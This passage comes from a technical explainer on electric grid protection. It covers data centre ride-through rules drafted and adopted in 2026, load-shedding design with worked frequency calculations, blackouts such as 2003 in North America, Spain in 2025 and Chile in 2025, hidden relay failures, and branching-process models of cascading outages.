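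| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected | Power the site takes from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | None | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second | Same as before |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit | Same as before |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds | May fall in proportion to the voltage |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds | May fall in proportion to the voltage |
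| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds | May fall as far as necessary |

After a voltage dip, the site must draw at least 90% of its previous power within two seconds of the voltage returning to normal. Cooling equipment may trip if the voltage falls below 35%, and the site can leave that equipment out of the 90% calculation.

During each dip of July 2024, the voltage fell below 50% of normal for less than 0.07 seconds. The draft would still have let owners run their computers on batteries during each dip, without exposing any servers to the low voltage. It would have required them to return the load to the grid within two seconds, which many battery systems already do. Rotary systems that need someone to transfer the load by hand could not comply without changes.

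The draft has stricter requirements for shallower dips. At 85% of normal voltage, for instance, a site must keep drawing power from the grid for up to two seconds, so its equipment has to work with a poor supply. Savalia expects such rules to be costly. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to a manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. Savalia also wants utilities to publish their reclosing practices, because data centre engineers cannot coordinate with a reclosing sequence they have not seen. This request is reasonable because much of the 2024 loss depended on the timing of the dips.

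The draft bans disturbance counters that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips or surges. If equipment limits make a counter necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six disturbances in 90 seconds. That just covers the sequences of 2024 and 2026, which both had six faults in a little over 80 seconds. A utility with a longer sequence, or two damaged lines reclosing at once, could still exceed that minimum.

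*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the limits that utilities within PJM have set for themselves. Dominion requires new large customers with power electronics to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power requires ride-through of at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A site that met only that minimum could have disconnected at the third dip in 2024, as the sites with counters did.

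Grid operators can still disconnect data centres deliberately under a ride-through rule. PJM's draft exempts a site from riding through low frequency when the site is following its load-shedding programme. Load shedding relieves a shortage of generation, whereas in July 2026 there was no shortage and the loss of demand created the imbalance.

### Rules in December 2026

The American rules for data centres are developing much as the rules for solar inverters did. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019, as Bernabeu noted, and mandatory standards came later.

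NERC began with alerts, which it can issue faster than a standard. The first was a Level 2 alert on large loads. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's findings from it pointed to the need for a Level 3 alert, the strongest kind, while NERC worked on binding rules. NERC issued the Level 3 alert on 4 May 2026, with responses due by 3 August. Its recommended actions cover the modelling, monitoring, operation and protection of computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines (NERC, 2026). At the time, the owners of these sites were not registered with NERC and its standards did not apply to them.

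On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest of the three events, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computational loads by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) cites several earlier disturbances and concludes that voluntary timelines do not provide enough certainty.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

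This first phase does not require any site to stay connected. According to PJM's August summary, the drafts would require grid owners to set connection rules and planners to specify what data they need, including when sites trip and how they recover. That information would have been useful in 2024, when the grid's operators did not anticipate the loss. NERC is expected to set minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

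Texas has moved faster. On 9 July 2026, its utility commission approved a ride-through rule for ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, and the rule took effect on 1 August. A commission staff member wrote that each new large computational load increases the reliability concerns (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). But the rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, as well as some with earlier signed agreements. It also delays full enforcement for voltages between 50 and 80% of normal until after 1 January 2028. Because exempt sites can keep their settings, the rule mainly limits how much the problem grows.

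At a FERC conference in October, PJM called for enforceable requirements for both new and existing large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). Covering existing loads is particularly important in PJM because about 10,000 megawatts of large computational load is already connected there. PJM forecasts additions of up to 30,000 megawatts by 2030.

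On 16 November PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements, which would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to meet them as a condition of connection. Existing sites would have a year from that date to comply, or a year from the start of commercial operation if that is later. Many data centres in northern Virginia could therefore keep their present settings until January 2028, even if FERC approves the proposal unchanged.

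## Disconnecting customers and plants on purpose to save the rest

Grid owners sometimes disconnect customers on purpose, because blacking out some districts for an hour is better than losing a whole region. This is called load shedding, and most of it is automatic. Some relays shed load when the frequency is low, and others when the local voltage is low.

A special protection scheme acts after a specific event that its designers have studied, such as the loss of two particular lines. It may trip chosen generators, disconnect customers or split the grid at places fixed in advance. All these schemes use ordinary relays and breakers, but they disconnect healthy equipment to protect the rest of the grid.

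### How fast the frequency falls

When an island is short of generation, its frequency falls at a rate that depends on the kinetic energy of its spinning machines. Engineers express this energy as H, the number of seconds it could supply the machines' full rated output. For conventional plants, H is usually a few seconds.

Suppose that the generators in an island have a combined rating of 10,000 megawatts and an H of 4 seconds, and that demand exceeds their output by 1,500 megawatts. The machines hold 40,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of it, or 800 megawatt-seconds. The shortage uses that up in 0.53 seconds. On a 60-cycle grid, a 1% drop is 0.6 cycles a second, so the frequency falls by about 1.1 cycles a second every second. In general, the initial rate of fall is

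f₀ × deficit / (2 × H × capacity),

where f₀ is the normal frequency. The next table applies this to several shortages, assuming that nothing slows the fall. It uses 59.3 cycles because load shedding often starts there, and 57.5 because generators may trip there to protect their turbines.

| Shortage, as a share of capacity | H | Fall per second | Time to reach 59.3 | Time to reach 57.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
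| 5% | 4 seconds | 0.4 cycles | 1.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 15% | 4 seconds | 1.1 cycles | 0.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 15% | 2 seconds | 2.3 cycles | 0.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 30% | 4 seconds | 2.3 cycles | 0.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

In the 10,000-megawatt island, the frequency falls below 59.5 hertz in under half a second. A real decline is often somewhat slower, because motors draw less power as they slow down and some generators can quickly increase their output. It can also be faster if plants trip during the decline. Either way, an operator would need more than two seconds to notice the shortage, choose which districts to black out and open the breakers.

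People may also fail to act when they have several minutes. In 1965 Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York City, stayed connected to a part of upstate New York that was short of power. Its generators had about 1,100 megawatts in reserve, and the Federal Power Commission calculated that the extra burden on them was initially 600 to 800 megawatts. But steam plants increase their output slowly. One large unit, which held 350 megawatts of the reserve, had added only about 80 after four or five minutes. By then the burden had grown to well over 1,000 megawatts.

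The operator on duty had full authority to shed load or disconnect from neighbouring systems. The company had not specified a frequency for either action, and the industry's general guidance was to keep systems connected if at all possible. The operator did not make a clear decision in time, and the city lost power about 12 minutes after the first trip in Ontario. The Commission thought that timely load shedding in parts of New York would probably have avoided a city-wide blackout. The northeastern utilities then adopted automatic load shedding at low frequency and a requirement that operators be able to shed load manually within ten minutes.

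### Stages, thresholds and delays

Engineers divide load shedding into stages because they don't know in advance how large a shortage will be. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, NERC's rules in 2004 required schemes that could shed at least 25 to 30% of demand in steps as frequency fell. The first step was at 59.3 cycles a second in the northeast and 59.5 in the region that included Ohio. The last was just above 57.5, so that relays would disconnect the final block of customers before generators started to trip.

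The stages have to be far enough apart in frequency for each to take effect before the next one trips. Suppose the 10,000-megawatt island sheds load in two stages of 1,500 megawatts each, at 59.3 and 59.0 hertz, and the relays and breakers need 0.2 seconds to disconnect the load.

| Shortage | Stages that trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW | First | Frequency stops falling at 59.08 |
| 3,000 MW | Both | Frequency stops falling at 58.7 |
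| 4,500 MW | Both | Frequency passes 57.5 after 1.3 seconds |

With the smallest shortage, the frequency falls by another 0.22 hertz while the breakers are opening. If the second stage were set at 59.1 hertz instead of 59.0, it would trip too, leaving the island with 1,500 megawatts of excess generation. The frequency would then rise as fast as it had fallen. With the largest shortage, the island collapses even though the scheme works as designed, because the two stages cannot disconnect enough load.

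Part of the Czech grid collapsed on 4 July 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), an overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, causing the area's two remaining connection points to trip. The resulting island was too imbalanced for load shedding to prevent an immediate collapse.

Low-voltage schemes are slower and more local. The Task Force describes typical ones as shedding several hundred megawatts in chosen city districts several seconds after the voltage falls to about 89 to 92% of normal. If the voltage keeps falling, they shed another block. The delay prevents them from reacting to the brief dips that short circuits cause, and there is usually time for it because an overloaded area can often survive for minutes at low voltage. In 2004 these schemes were optional in North America.

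Spain disconnects the pumps at pumped-storage plants first. They push water uphill for later use, so they can stop without inconveniencing anyone. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) lists the stages of disconnection that operated during the blackout, on a grid whose normal frequency is 50 cycles a second.

| Frequency | Load disconnected in Spain |
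|---|---|
| 49.5 | About 2,000 MW of pumps |
| 49.3 | Another 588 MW of pumps |
| 49.0 and below | 1,402 MW of large customers on the transmission grid, plus customers on local networks |

### The St. Lawrence plant in 1965

Disconnecting generators can save an area that suddenly has too much generation. In 1965 the St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant at Massena, New York, supplied nearby factories and sent the rest of its power to distant cities. If the lines to those cities opened, the plant would produce far more power than the factories could use. Its turbines would speed up, and the surge could disconnect the factories as well.

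When two 230-kilovolt lines out of the plant opened on 9 November, an automatic scheme designed for this case immediately tripped five of the plant's 16 generators. The other 11 kept supplying the aluminium works, a General Motors factory, the city of Plattsburgh and its air base. The Federal Power Commission thought that the whole Massena area would probably have lost power if all 16 generators had stayed connected.

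The scheme could act before the frequency rose, because the lines opening meant there would be a surplus. Its designers knew the local demand, so they could also estimate how many generators to trip. The generators at Beck, on the Niagara River, had no such scheme, because nobody had expected all five lines to the north to open at once. Special protection schemes can act very quickly and by about the right amount, but their main weakness is that they only work for events someone has anticipated.

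### Load shedding in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, low-frequency relays disconnected customers in every part of the Northeast island. The Task Force reports the following amounts, some in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

| Area | Load shed | What happened to the area |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Over 1,883 MVA | Cleveland and its surroundings lost power |
| Michigan | 2,835 MW | The east, including Detroit, lost power |
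| New York | 10,648 MW | Most of the east lost power, and much of the west kept it |
| Northern New Jersey | 1,324 MVA | Lost power along with New York City |
| Ontario | 7,800 MW | Most of the province lost power |
| New England | 1,098 MW | Most of the region kept power |

New York shed the most load, about two-thirds of it in the east. The frequency there fell quickly to below 58 cycles a second, and relays disconnected 7,115 megawatts. Consolidated Edison alone lost more than 40% of its load this way. This was not enough, because the area had been importing power before it became an island and its plants were now tripping. Rapid voltage changes also made the relays disconnect less load than planners had expected. The Task Force thought the area might have recovered if it had separated more slowly and with more generators running, but that the size and speed of the swings made this unlikely.

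In Ontario, the first stage disconnected 3,000 megawatts of demand at 59.3 cycles. Almost at the same time, line trips left the Beck and Saunders hydroelectric plants, with 2,300 megawatts of output, connected to western New York instead of to most of Ontario. After breakers briefly reconnected the two sides, the second stage disconnected another 4,800 megawatts of demand at about 58.8 cycles. The lines to New York then opened for good. Ontario was still sending 2,500 megawatts to Michigan and Ohio. Together, the lost hydroelectric output and these exports came to 4,800 megawatts, which roughly cancelled the second stage. The frequency fell to 56 cycles, and most of the province shut down 48 seconds after the final separation from New York.

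Western New York instead had too much generation. It had gained the output of the two Canadian plants just as its own relays were disconnecting customers, and its frequency rose to 63.4 cycles a second, which tripped several nuclear units. The remaining generation and demand then came into balance, with about half of the earlier load still connected. Utilities later used this island to restart the grid in both New York and Ontario.

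New England is the best example of an island that survived, but load shedding was only part of the reason. Before the blackout the region was exporting close to 600 megawatts to New York, so it had generation to spare when the connections opened. The Task Force attributes the island's survival to the near balance between generation and demand.

New England's voltage then rose too high because its load had fallen, and relays disconnected capacitors to bring it down. Minutes later, much of the industrial equipment that had dropped out restarted automatically. The voltage fell again, now with fewer capacitors to support it, and parts of the region were at risk of collapse. To prevent this, operators disconnected 505 megawatts of load by hand in Connecticut and western Massachusetts by 4:40 p.m., about half an hour after the region had separated.

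### Ohio before and after the separation

Cleveland and Akron had low-frequency relays in 2003 but no low-voltage scheme. The low-frequency relays could not help during the hour FirstEnergy was losing lines, because northern Ohio was still connected to the rest of the huge eastern grid. Overloading one city's supply lines lowers that city's voltage but barely changes the frequency of the whole grid.

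The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the cascade. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts in the area the blackout eventually affected. With less demand in the two cities, the remaining lines would have carried less current at a higher voltage, and both changes move a distance relay's reading away from its trip zone.

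The finding concerns the effect of shedding that much load, but a real scheme would also have had to shed it in time. If engineers had set the voltage limit too low, or had set the scheme to shed load in small blocks with long delays, the Sammis-Star line might have opened first. The scheme would still have had an advantage over FirstEnergy's operators because its relays would have measured the voltage directly instead of depending on the control room's failed alarms.

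A few minutes later, relays in Cleveland disconnected about 1,750 megawatts of load because of low frequency. This was more than the amount that might have prevented the cascade, but the area had by then lost its lines to the rest of the grid, and it still blacked out. Shedding load before Sammis-Star tripped would only have needed to relieve overloaded lines that were still delivering power. After the separation, it had to make up for all the power those lines had been bringing in and for the generators that had tripped.

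### Shedding load when the voltage is too high

In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the loss of plants that had been generating power and absorbing reactive power made the frequency too low and the voltage too high at the same time. An early timeline by ENTSO-E (2025) shows the frequency falling to 48.0 cycles a second between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21, so the relays went through their stages within about three seconds.

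Disconnecting customers raises the voltage as well as the frequency. The electric field around a high-voltage line supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power, while the magnetic field consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. For example, a 400-kilovolt line might supply 100 megavars and have a reactance, the part of its impedance due to the magnetic field, of 50 ohms. If its voltage stays near 400 kilovolts, its magnetic field consumes (P/400)² × 50 megavars, where P is the load in megawatts.

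| Load on the line | Reactive power consumed | Net effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 200 megavars | Consumes 100 megavars |
| 400 MW | 50 megavars | Supplies 50 megavars |
| 0 MW | 0 megavars | Supplies 100 megavars |

Halving the load on this line leaves the grid with 150 megavars more reactive power. Many customers' motors also absorb reactive power, so the grid has still more when relays disconnect them. The extra reactive power raises the voltage. A scheme in Ohio to disconnect customers at low voltage would have relied on this rise. In Spain the voltage was already above its limit, so the rise pushed more power plants towards their trip settings.

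The Spanish government's report on the blackout concludes that load shedding worked as designed but probably made the high voltage worse. Red Eléctrica adds that it spread the high voltage from the south, where most of the plants had tripped, to the northern half of the country. Neither account shows that Spain would have kept its power without load shedding. At 12:33:23, after the frequency had fallen below the last load-shedding threshold, the voltage in places was still more than 20% above normal, and the government's report notes that plants would have kept disconnecting at that level anyway. Without load shedding, the frequency would also have fallen faster.

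The evidence that every stage operated correctly is incomplete. In June, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that load shedding had worked correctly on its own transmission grid, but that it lacked the information to assess the local networks.

According to the Spanish government, once the collapse was under way, only absorbing enough reactive power could have contained it. Spain already had some of the equipment for this, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about 58% of the capacity of its manually switched reactors was in use at 12:32. Automatic switching might have used more of it, though it would have had to cope with the oscillations earlier that day, when operators disconnected reactors because of low voltage. ENTSO-E recommends that countries update their defence plans, which include load shedding, to handle fast voltage changes.

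### Splitting the grid

The Task Force used simulations to examine whether any region could have protected itself on 14 August 2003 by disconnecting from the rest of the grid before the cascade arrived, and concluded that such schemes would have been ineffective. Separating can itself set off power swings as damaging as the one it is meant to block, and no event or measurement that day could have triggered a scheme in time.

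Red Eléctrica reached a similar conclusion about Spain. The country's transmission grid is a dense mesh, and nobody could predict which substations a rise in voltage would affect. A scheme that cut off the affected part might therefore leave an unbalanced island on either side. These arguments are stronger for a dense grid than for two regions joined by only a few lines. The lines between Spain and France did open, which kept the collapse out of most of France.

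A scheme that splits the grid can also black out the area it cuts off. On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line that brought power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. More power then reached San Diego from the north, on lines that passed the San Onofre nuclear plant. A separation scheme there was set to cut San Diego off from the Los Angeles area if the current on these lines exceeded 8,000 amperes. Over the next 11 minutes, further trips to the east pushed more power onto this route. Another special scheme caused one of these trips by disconnecting generators to relieve an overloaded line in the Imperial Valley.

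The current passed the limit and the San Onofre scheme operated. San Diego lost its last major source of outside power, and both reactors at the plant shut down. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from collapsing, and about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico lost power. The afternoon's trouble had begun with an ordinary N-1 event. Each scheme relieved the lines it monitored, but together they cut off the city. FERC and NERC, which investigated the blackout together, criticised the owners for not having studied how their protection schemes would affect one another.

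During the 2003 blackout, a special protection scheme in New Brunswick acted as if a line had been lost when it was still in service. This error can occur whenever a scheme detects an event indirectly, from signs such as a sudden change in power flow, because a large power swing can produce the same signs. Designers can reduce the risk by also requiring a signal that the line's breakers have opened. But the scheme then depends on a communication link and may not act after a real loss if the link fails.

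### What a designer has to check

The load a scheme disconnects depends on the time of day. A block that draws 500 megawatts on a hot afternoon may draw 250 at night, so engineers have to check the size of each stage against several levels of demand. If rooftop solar panels have a district exporting power at midday, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

The order of disconnections matters as much as the amount, and power plants should come last. In Spain, a gas-fired plant in the east tripped when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, the level at which the first pumps disconnected. The voltage at its substation was 419.6 kilovolts, within the normal range. Red Eléctrica calls this trip undesired, because it removed voltage control and inertia just as load shedding was beginning.

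To check whether customers would be disconnected fast enough, a designer can use the frequency formula with the fewest spinning machines the island might have and the largest shortage it might face. If the frequency would reach the plants' trip settings before the breakers open, adding more stages won't help. The designer then has to start disconnecting customers at a higher frequency, or use a special scheme triggered by the event itself. But a higher threshold will sometimes black out customers during a dip that the grid would have survived.

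The designer also has to consider that disconnecting load can correct a low frequency but make a high voltage worse. A relay that measures only frequency will shed load even when the voltage is already high. Blocking the relay at high voltage would not be safe, because the frequency could then fall until the generators tripped. It may be better to let the relay shed load and connect reactors at the same time to lower the voltage, provided the reactors can respond within a second or so.

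Controls not usually considered part of load shedding can work against it. Earlier on 28 April, operators had switched the direct-current link between Spain and France to a constant export of 1,000 megawatts, which helped to damp the oscillations. The link had no frequency control because the French grid operator had declined to activate it when the two countries designed the link, so it kept exporting the same amount while relays in Spain were disconnecting customers for lack of power. This export cancelled about 70% of the relief from disconnecting the large customers on the transmission grid.

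## Testing many triggers together

A technician usually tests a relay by feeding it artificial currents and voltages and checking that it trips at its setting. Such a test would have missed the outdated setting at Beck in 1965, and it cannot show how a trip would affect other relays. The protection schemes that together cut off San Diego in 2011 each relieved the lines they monitored, so testing each one separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

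### Defects that stay hidden

Some defects have no effect until something else goes wrong nearby. In the 1990s, Arun Phadke of Virginia Tech, James Thorp of Cornell and their colleagues called these defects "hidden failures". *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defines one as a defect that remains undetected until another event causes it to start a cascade. The defect can be a broken component, an unsuitable setting or a wrong connection.

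Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, shows how the wiring determines whether a defect stays hidden. If a distance relay's zone 1 contact sticks closed, the line trips immediately and its owner finds the problem. The zone 3 circuit has two contacts in series, one for the relay and one for its timer. If the timer's contact sticks closed, the line keeps running because the relay's contact is still open. When a distant fault later occurs in zone 3, the line trips without the intended delay, before the relays nearer the fault can clear it.

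A defect's region of vulnerability is the part of the grid where a fault would expose the defect. For the stuck timer, this is the area zone 3 covers. Surachet Tamronglak's dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), proposed ranking these regions by how badly a needless trip there would affect the grid's stability, so that owners could inspect the most dangerous relays first.

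A hidden failure contributed to a blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996. According to *An Importance Sampling Application* (Bae and Thorp, 1998), the blackout began with a flashover near a 345-kilovolt line from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming. A relay then wrongly disconnected another of the plant's lines, which triggered an automatic scheme that led to the loss of two generating units.

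### How often relays are involved

Engineers often repeat that relays play a part in about three-quarters of major disturbances. The figure comes from *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996), which cites a study of the significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988. The study found that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the major ones. That wording could include relays that tripped correctly.

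Later versions of this claim are stronger. Elizondo (2003), in *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures*, writes that Virginia Tech's research showed hidden failures contributing to 70 to 80% of wide-area disturbances. But relays can spread a blackout without any defect, so a relay's involvement in a disturbance does not establish that it had a hidden failure.

Power Magazine reports more recent NERC shares for 2007, and RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026) reports them for 2023 and 2024. NERC uses "misoperation" to mean a failure to trip when needed, a needless trip or a trip at the wrong speed.

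| Period | Events counted | What counts as involvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1988 | Major disturbances | Relays involved in any way | 75% |
| 2007 | Disturbances of category 2 and above | Protection was a causal factor | Nearly 45% |
| 2023 | 70 transmission-related events | A misoperation | 66% |
| 2024 | 60 transmission-related events | A misoperation | 57% |

Only the last two rows can be compared, because the others count different things. NERC attributes the drop between those two rows to its work on reducing misoperations, but a one-year change in so few events is weak evidence for that.

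NERC also tracks how often protection goes wrong in everyday use. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines each region's misoperation rate as misoperations divided by total protection operations. In the western region, the rate was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). Incorrect settings caused 41% of these misoperations, and failed or malfunctioning relays caused 14%. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a 2024 rate of nearly 6% in the region covered by MRO, another of NERC's regional bodies.

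A 4.3% misoperation rate is tolerable when a fault requires only one or two relays to act. If a disturbance requires ten operations, each with an independent 4.3% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one misoperation is about 36%. The risk in a large disturbance may be higher, because the 4.3% rate comes mostly from operations on ordinary days, and a strained grid exposes defects that stay hidden under normal conditions.

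### Chile, 25 February 2025

Chile's national blackout began when a healthy line tripped needlessly. The line's two 500-kilovolt circuits were carrying about 1,800 megawatts to the centre and south from the north, which has many solar and wind plants. Each circuit had two sets of differential relays, which depend on a communication link between the ends of the line.

Chile's grid operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, published its official investigation, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), three weeks later. It found that the differential function in the first set had been inactive because a communication module had failed. The second set was working normally over a backup channel. The first set tripped both circuits at 3:15:41 p.m., while it was resynchronising its link. The operator found no fault on the line or elsewhere on the grid.

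The line's owner, Interchile, called the trip unexpected and said it was still investigating the cause. It also said it had done no maintenance on this equipment for 24 months. But according to AméricaEconomía, the operator says Interchile's staff were on site trying to restore the channel. In *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, Velar (2025), who manages electrical studies at the operator, attributes the trip to this manual work.

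The healthy second set could not prevent the trip, because either set could open the breakers by itself. The operator was meeting the N-1 criterion, but the relays removed two circuits at once.

The power moved to parallel 220-kilovolt lines and swung so strongly that their relays opened them too. After 1.6 seconds the country's grid had split into two islands. The southern island was short of generation and collapsed about five seconds later. The northern island had too much generation and lasted about four minutes, until high voltage caused plants and customers to disconnect one after another. Chile lost all 11,066 megawatts of its demand.

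Velar compares recordings from the southern island with a simulation in which all protection works correctly and the island survives. In reality, about 1,450 megawatts of generation disconnected earlier than expected. The frequency settled briefly at 48.5 cycles a second, then fell to 47.5, where Chile's grid code allows generators to disconnect, and the remaining plants tripped.

Load shedding also went wrong. Peña, a journalist at the newspaper *Diario Financiero*, describes a report by a university team led by Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile, which found that the load-shedding relays had disconnected small generators along with customers. A frequency relay that opens its breaker on time will pass an individual test, even if the breaker also disconnects power plants that the island needs.

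The team concluded that both islands could have survived if all the generators had stayed connected and load shedding had worked as instructed. In the north, renewable plants would also have had to reduce their output as the frequency rose. Meeting these conditions would have been difficult because many separately owned devices had to act correctly within seconds. A 2020 defence plan had called for a scheme to split the grid into two islands, and the team also criticised the delay of more than five years in building it.

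The operator commissioned this report, and the operator's board was facing charges over the blackout when the findings came out. But the team criticised the operator and the regulator as well as the companies. In November 2026 a court annulled the regulator's fines on five board members, finding no proof of specific negligent conduct linking them to the blackout, according to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026).

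### What a joint test involves

A joint test starts with the settings actually in the equipment, because an owner's records may be out of date or incomplete. After the February 2025 blackout, Chile's operator told small generators to check their protection settings against the grid code and asked for data on load shedding, but both steps would have been more useful before the blackout.

Engineers then simulate one loss after another. A grid with 1,000 lines and generators has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Bae and Thorp note that major disturbances typically involve six or seven unlikely events in a row, so nobody can check every combination.

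The method focuses on sequences in which one trip exposes hidden failures nearby. When a line opens, every line that shares a substation with it has some chance of tripping needlessly, and that chance is higher if the load brings the line's reading close to its zone 3 limit. The program randomly selects which of these lines trip, recalculates the power flows, and repeats the process with the neighbours of the newly tripped lines.

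If a line has four neighbours and each has a 1% chance of tripping needlessly, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. Long sequences of such trips are much rarer. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 20%, ordinary simulation needs about 100 million runs. Bae and Thorp therefore use importance sampling, which makes the rare trips artificially common and then corrects the results for this.

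If each of seven exposed lines has a 1% chance of tripping needlessly, the probability that a particular three trip and the other four do not is 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or about one in a million. If the program raises each chance to 50%, this sequence occurs about once in 128 runs. Each occurrence then counts as 0.000123 of an event, which is the true probability divided by the artificial one.

Bae and Thorp applied this to a simplified model of the western grid with 203 lines and 29 generators. In one example, 1,000 runs starting from the loss of the same line produced 163 different sequences, but seven of them accounted for almost all the risk. An owner could start by inspecting the relays in those seven. But the results depend on assumed probabilities of hidden failure, and the model counted a disturbance as major even if it isolated only one substation.

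The simulation also has to include the relays. A steady-state model calculates the flows after each outage as if the power swings had already died away. It is fast and suits slow overloads, but it misses relays that trip during a swing. A dynamic model simulates the swings in very small time steps and can compare each relay's reading with its setting at every one.

The investigators of the 2003 blackout used simulation time steps of a quarter of a cycle, or 1/240 of a second. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published simulated line loadings from the loss of the Sammis-Star line until 4:10:38.4 p.m., just before northern Ohio separated from Pennsylvania. Simulating those 4 minutes and 41 seconds at a quarter of a cycle per step takes about 67,500 steps.

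The last stages of the cascade are much harder to simulate, partly because the Task Force never learned why many of the generators tripped. A model cannot predict a trip if the setting that caused it was never reported. Investigators can enter the known trips by hand and check whether the simulated flows between trips match the recordings, but this does not test whether the model would have predicted the trips.

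Newer programs try to combine the two kinds of model. One hybrid tool for studying cascades, described in *IEEE Access* in June 2025, also simulates protection. A hybrid can reserve the slow, detailed calculation for the seconds when relays are likely to respond to swings.

Comparing the model with recordings shows whether it can be trusted. For the Chilean blackout, Velar presents the universities' simulated frequency alongside the recorded frequency for both islands. This tests the model on a real event, but the modellers already knew what had happened. The test also depends on the quality of the records, and the university team found fault recordings that were missing or had the wrong times. A harder test would be to predict which relays will trip in the next disturbance and then check, which is possible because small disturbances are frequent enough.

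### How many trips follow from one

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and their colleagues also use a much simpler model that leaves out the lines and relays altogether. It treats a cascade as a branching process, a type of model that also describes the early spread of an epidemic. Each trip causes on average L further trips, each of those causes L more, and so on. If L is below 1, a single initial trip leads on average to a total of

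1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1/(1 − L) trips.

The average is a poor guide to the worst cases. The table is based on the assumption that the number of further trips follows a Poisson distribution with mean L, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

| L | Average total | Chance of 10 or more trips | Chance of 100 or more trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.02% | Negligible |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | Less than one in a billion |
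| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1 | No finite average | 26% | 8% |

At L = 0.9 most cascades are still short, and 41% end with the first trip. An operator could therefore see years of small disturbances on a grid where one initial trip in 60 would start a cascade of 100 or more trips.

To estimate L from utility records, Dobson and colleagues group line outages into cascades by their timing. A gap of more than an hour between outages starts a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new round. L is the number of outages after the first rounds divided by the number in all rounds. If 1,000 initial outages led to 250 more, L would be 250/1,250, or 0.2. Ren and Dobson (2008) applied the method to nine years of outages on a grid with about 200 lines and found an average L well below one half. Dobson later found that L rises as a cascade continues, so an average dominated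 by short cascades understates the risk of further outages after several rounds.

Comparing the megawatts lost in successive waves of a single event gives a cruder estimate. In Virginia in July 2026, the second wave of data centres to disconnect was 0.37 times the size of the first. In Spain in 2025, the second group of plant trips was 2.0 times the size of the first, and the third was 1.3 times the size of the second. A cascade with ratios above 1 grows until nothing is left to disconnect or the affected area is separated from the rest of the grid. These events were large enough to investigate, so their ratios are higher than those of a typical disturbance.

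The branching model assumes that a trip has the same average effect wherever it occurs. Engineers can use it to detect that a grid is close to L = 1, but not to identify which relay to change.

### Small blackouts and large ones

Large blackouts are rare, but much more common than they would be if blackout sizes followed a bell curve. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) examined 15 years of North American blackouts and found that the sizes have a heavy tail, close to a power law. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found strong support for the same pattern in NERC's data for 1984 to 2006. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Large blackouts then account for as much of the total loss as small ones.

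A branching process also produces a power law when L is close to 1. Dobson, Carreras, Lynch and Newman (2007) suggest that grids drift towards this critical point. Demand grows and owners use up spare capacity, which raises L until blackouts occur. Owners then strengthen the parts that failed, and L falls again.

The group's OPA simulation puts this into practice. Each simulated day, demand rises slightly and some lines fail at random. The program reroutes the power, and overloaded lines may fail in turn. After a blackout, the program adds capacity to the lines involved, which is the only way lines are upgraded in the basic model.

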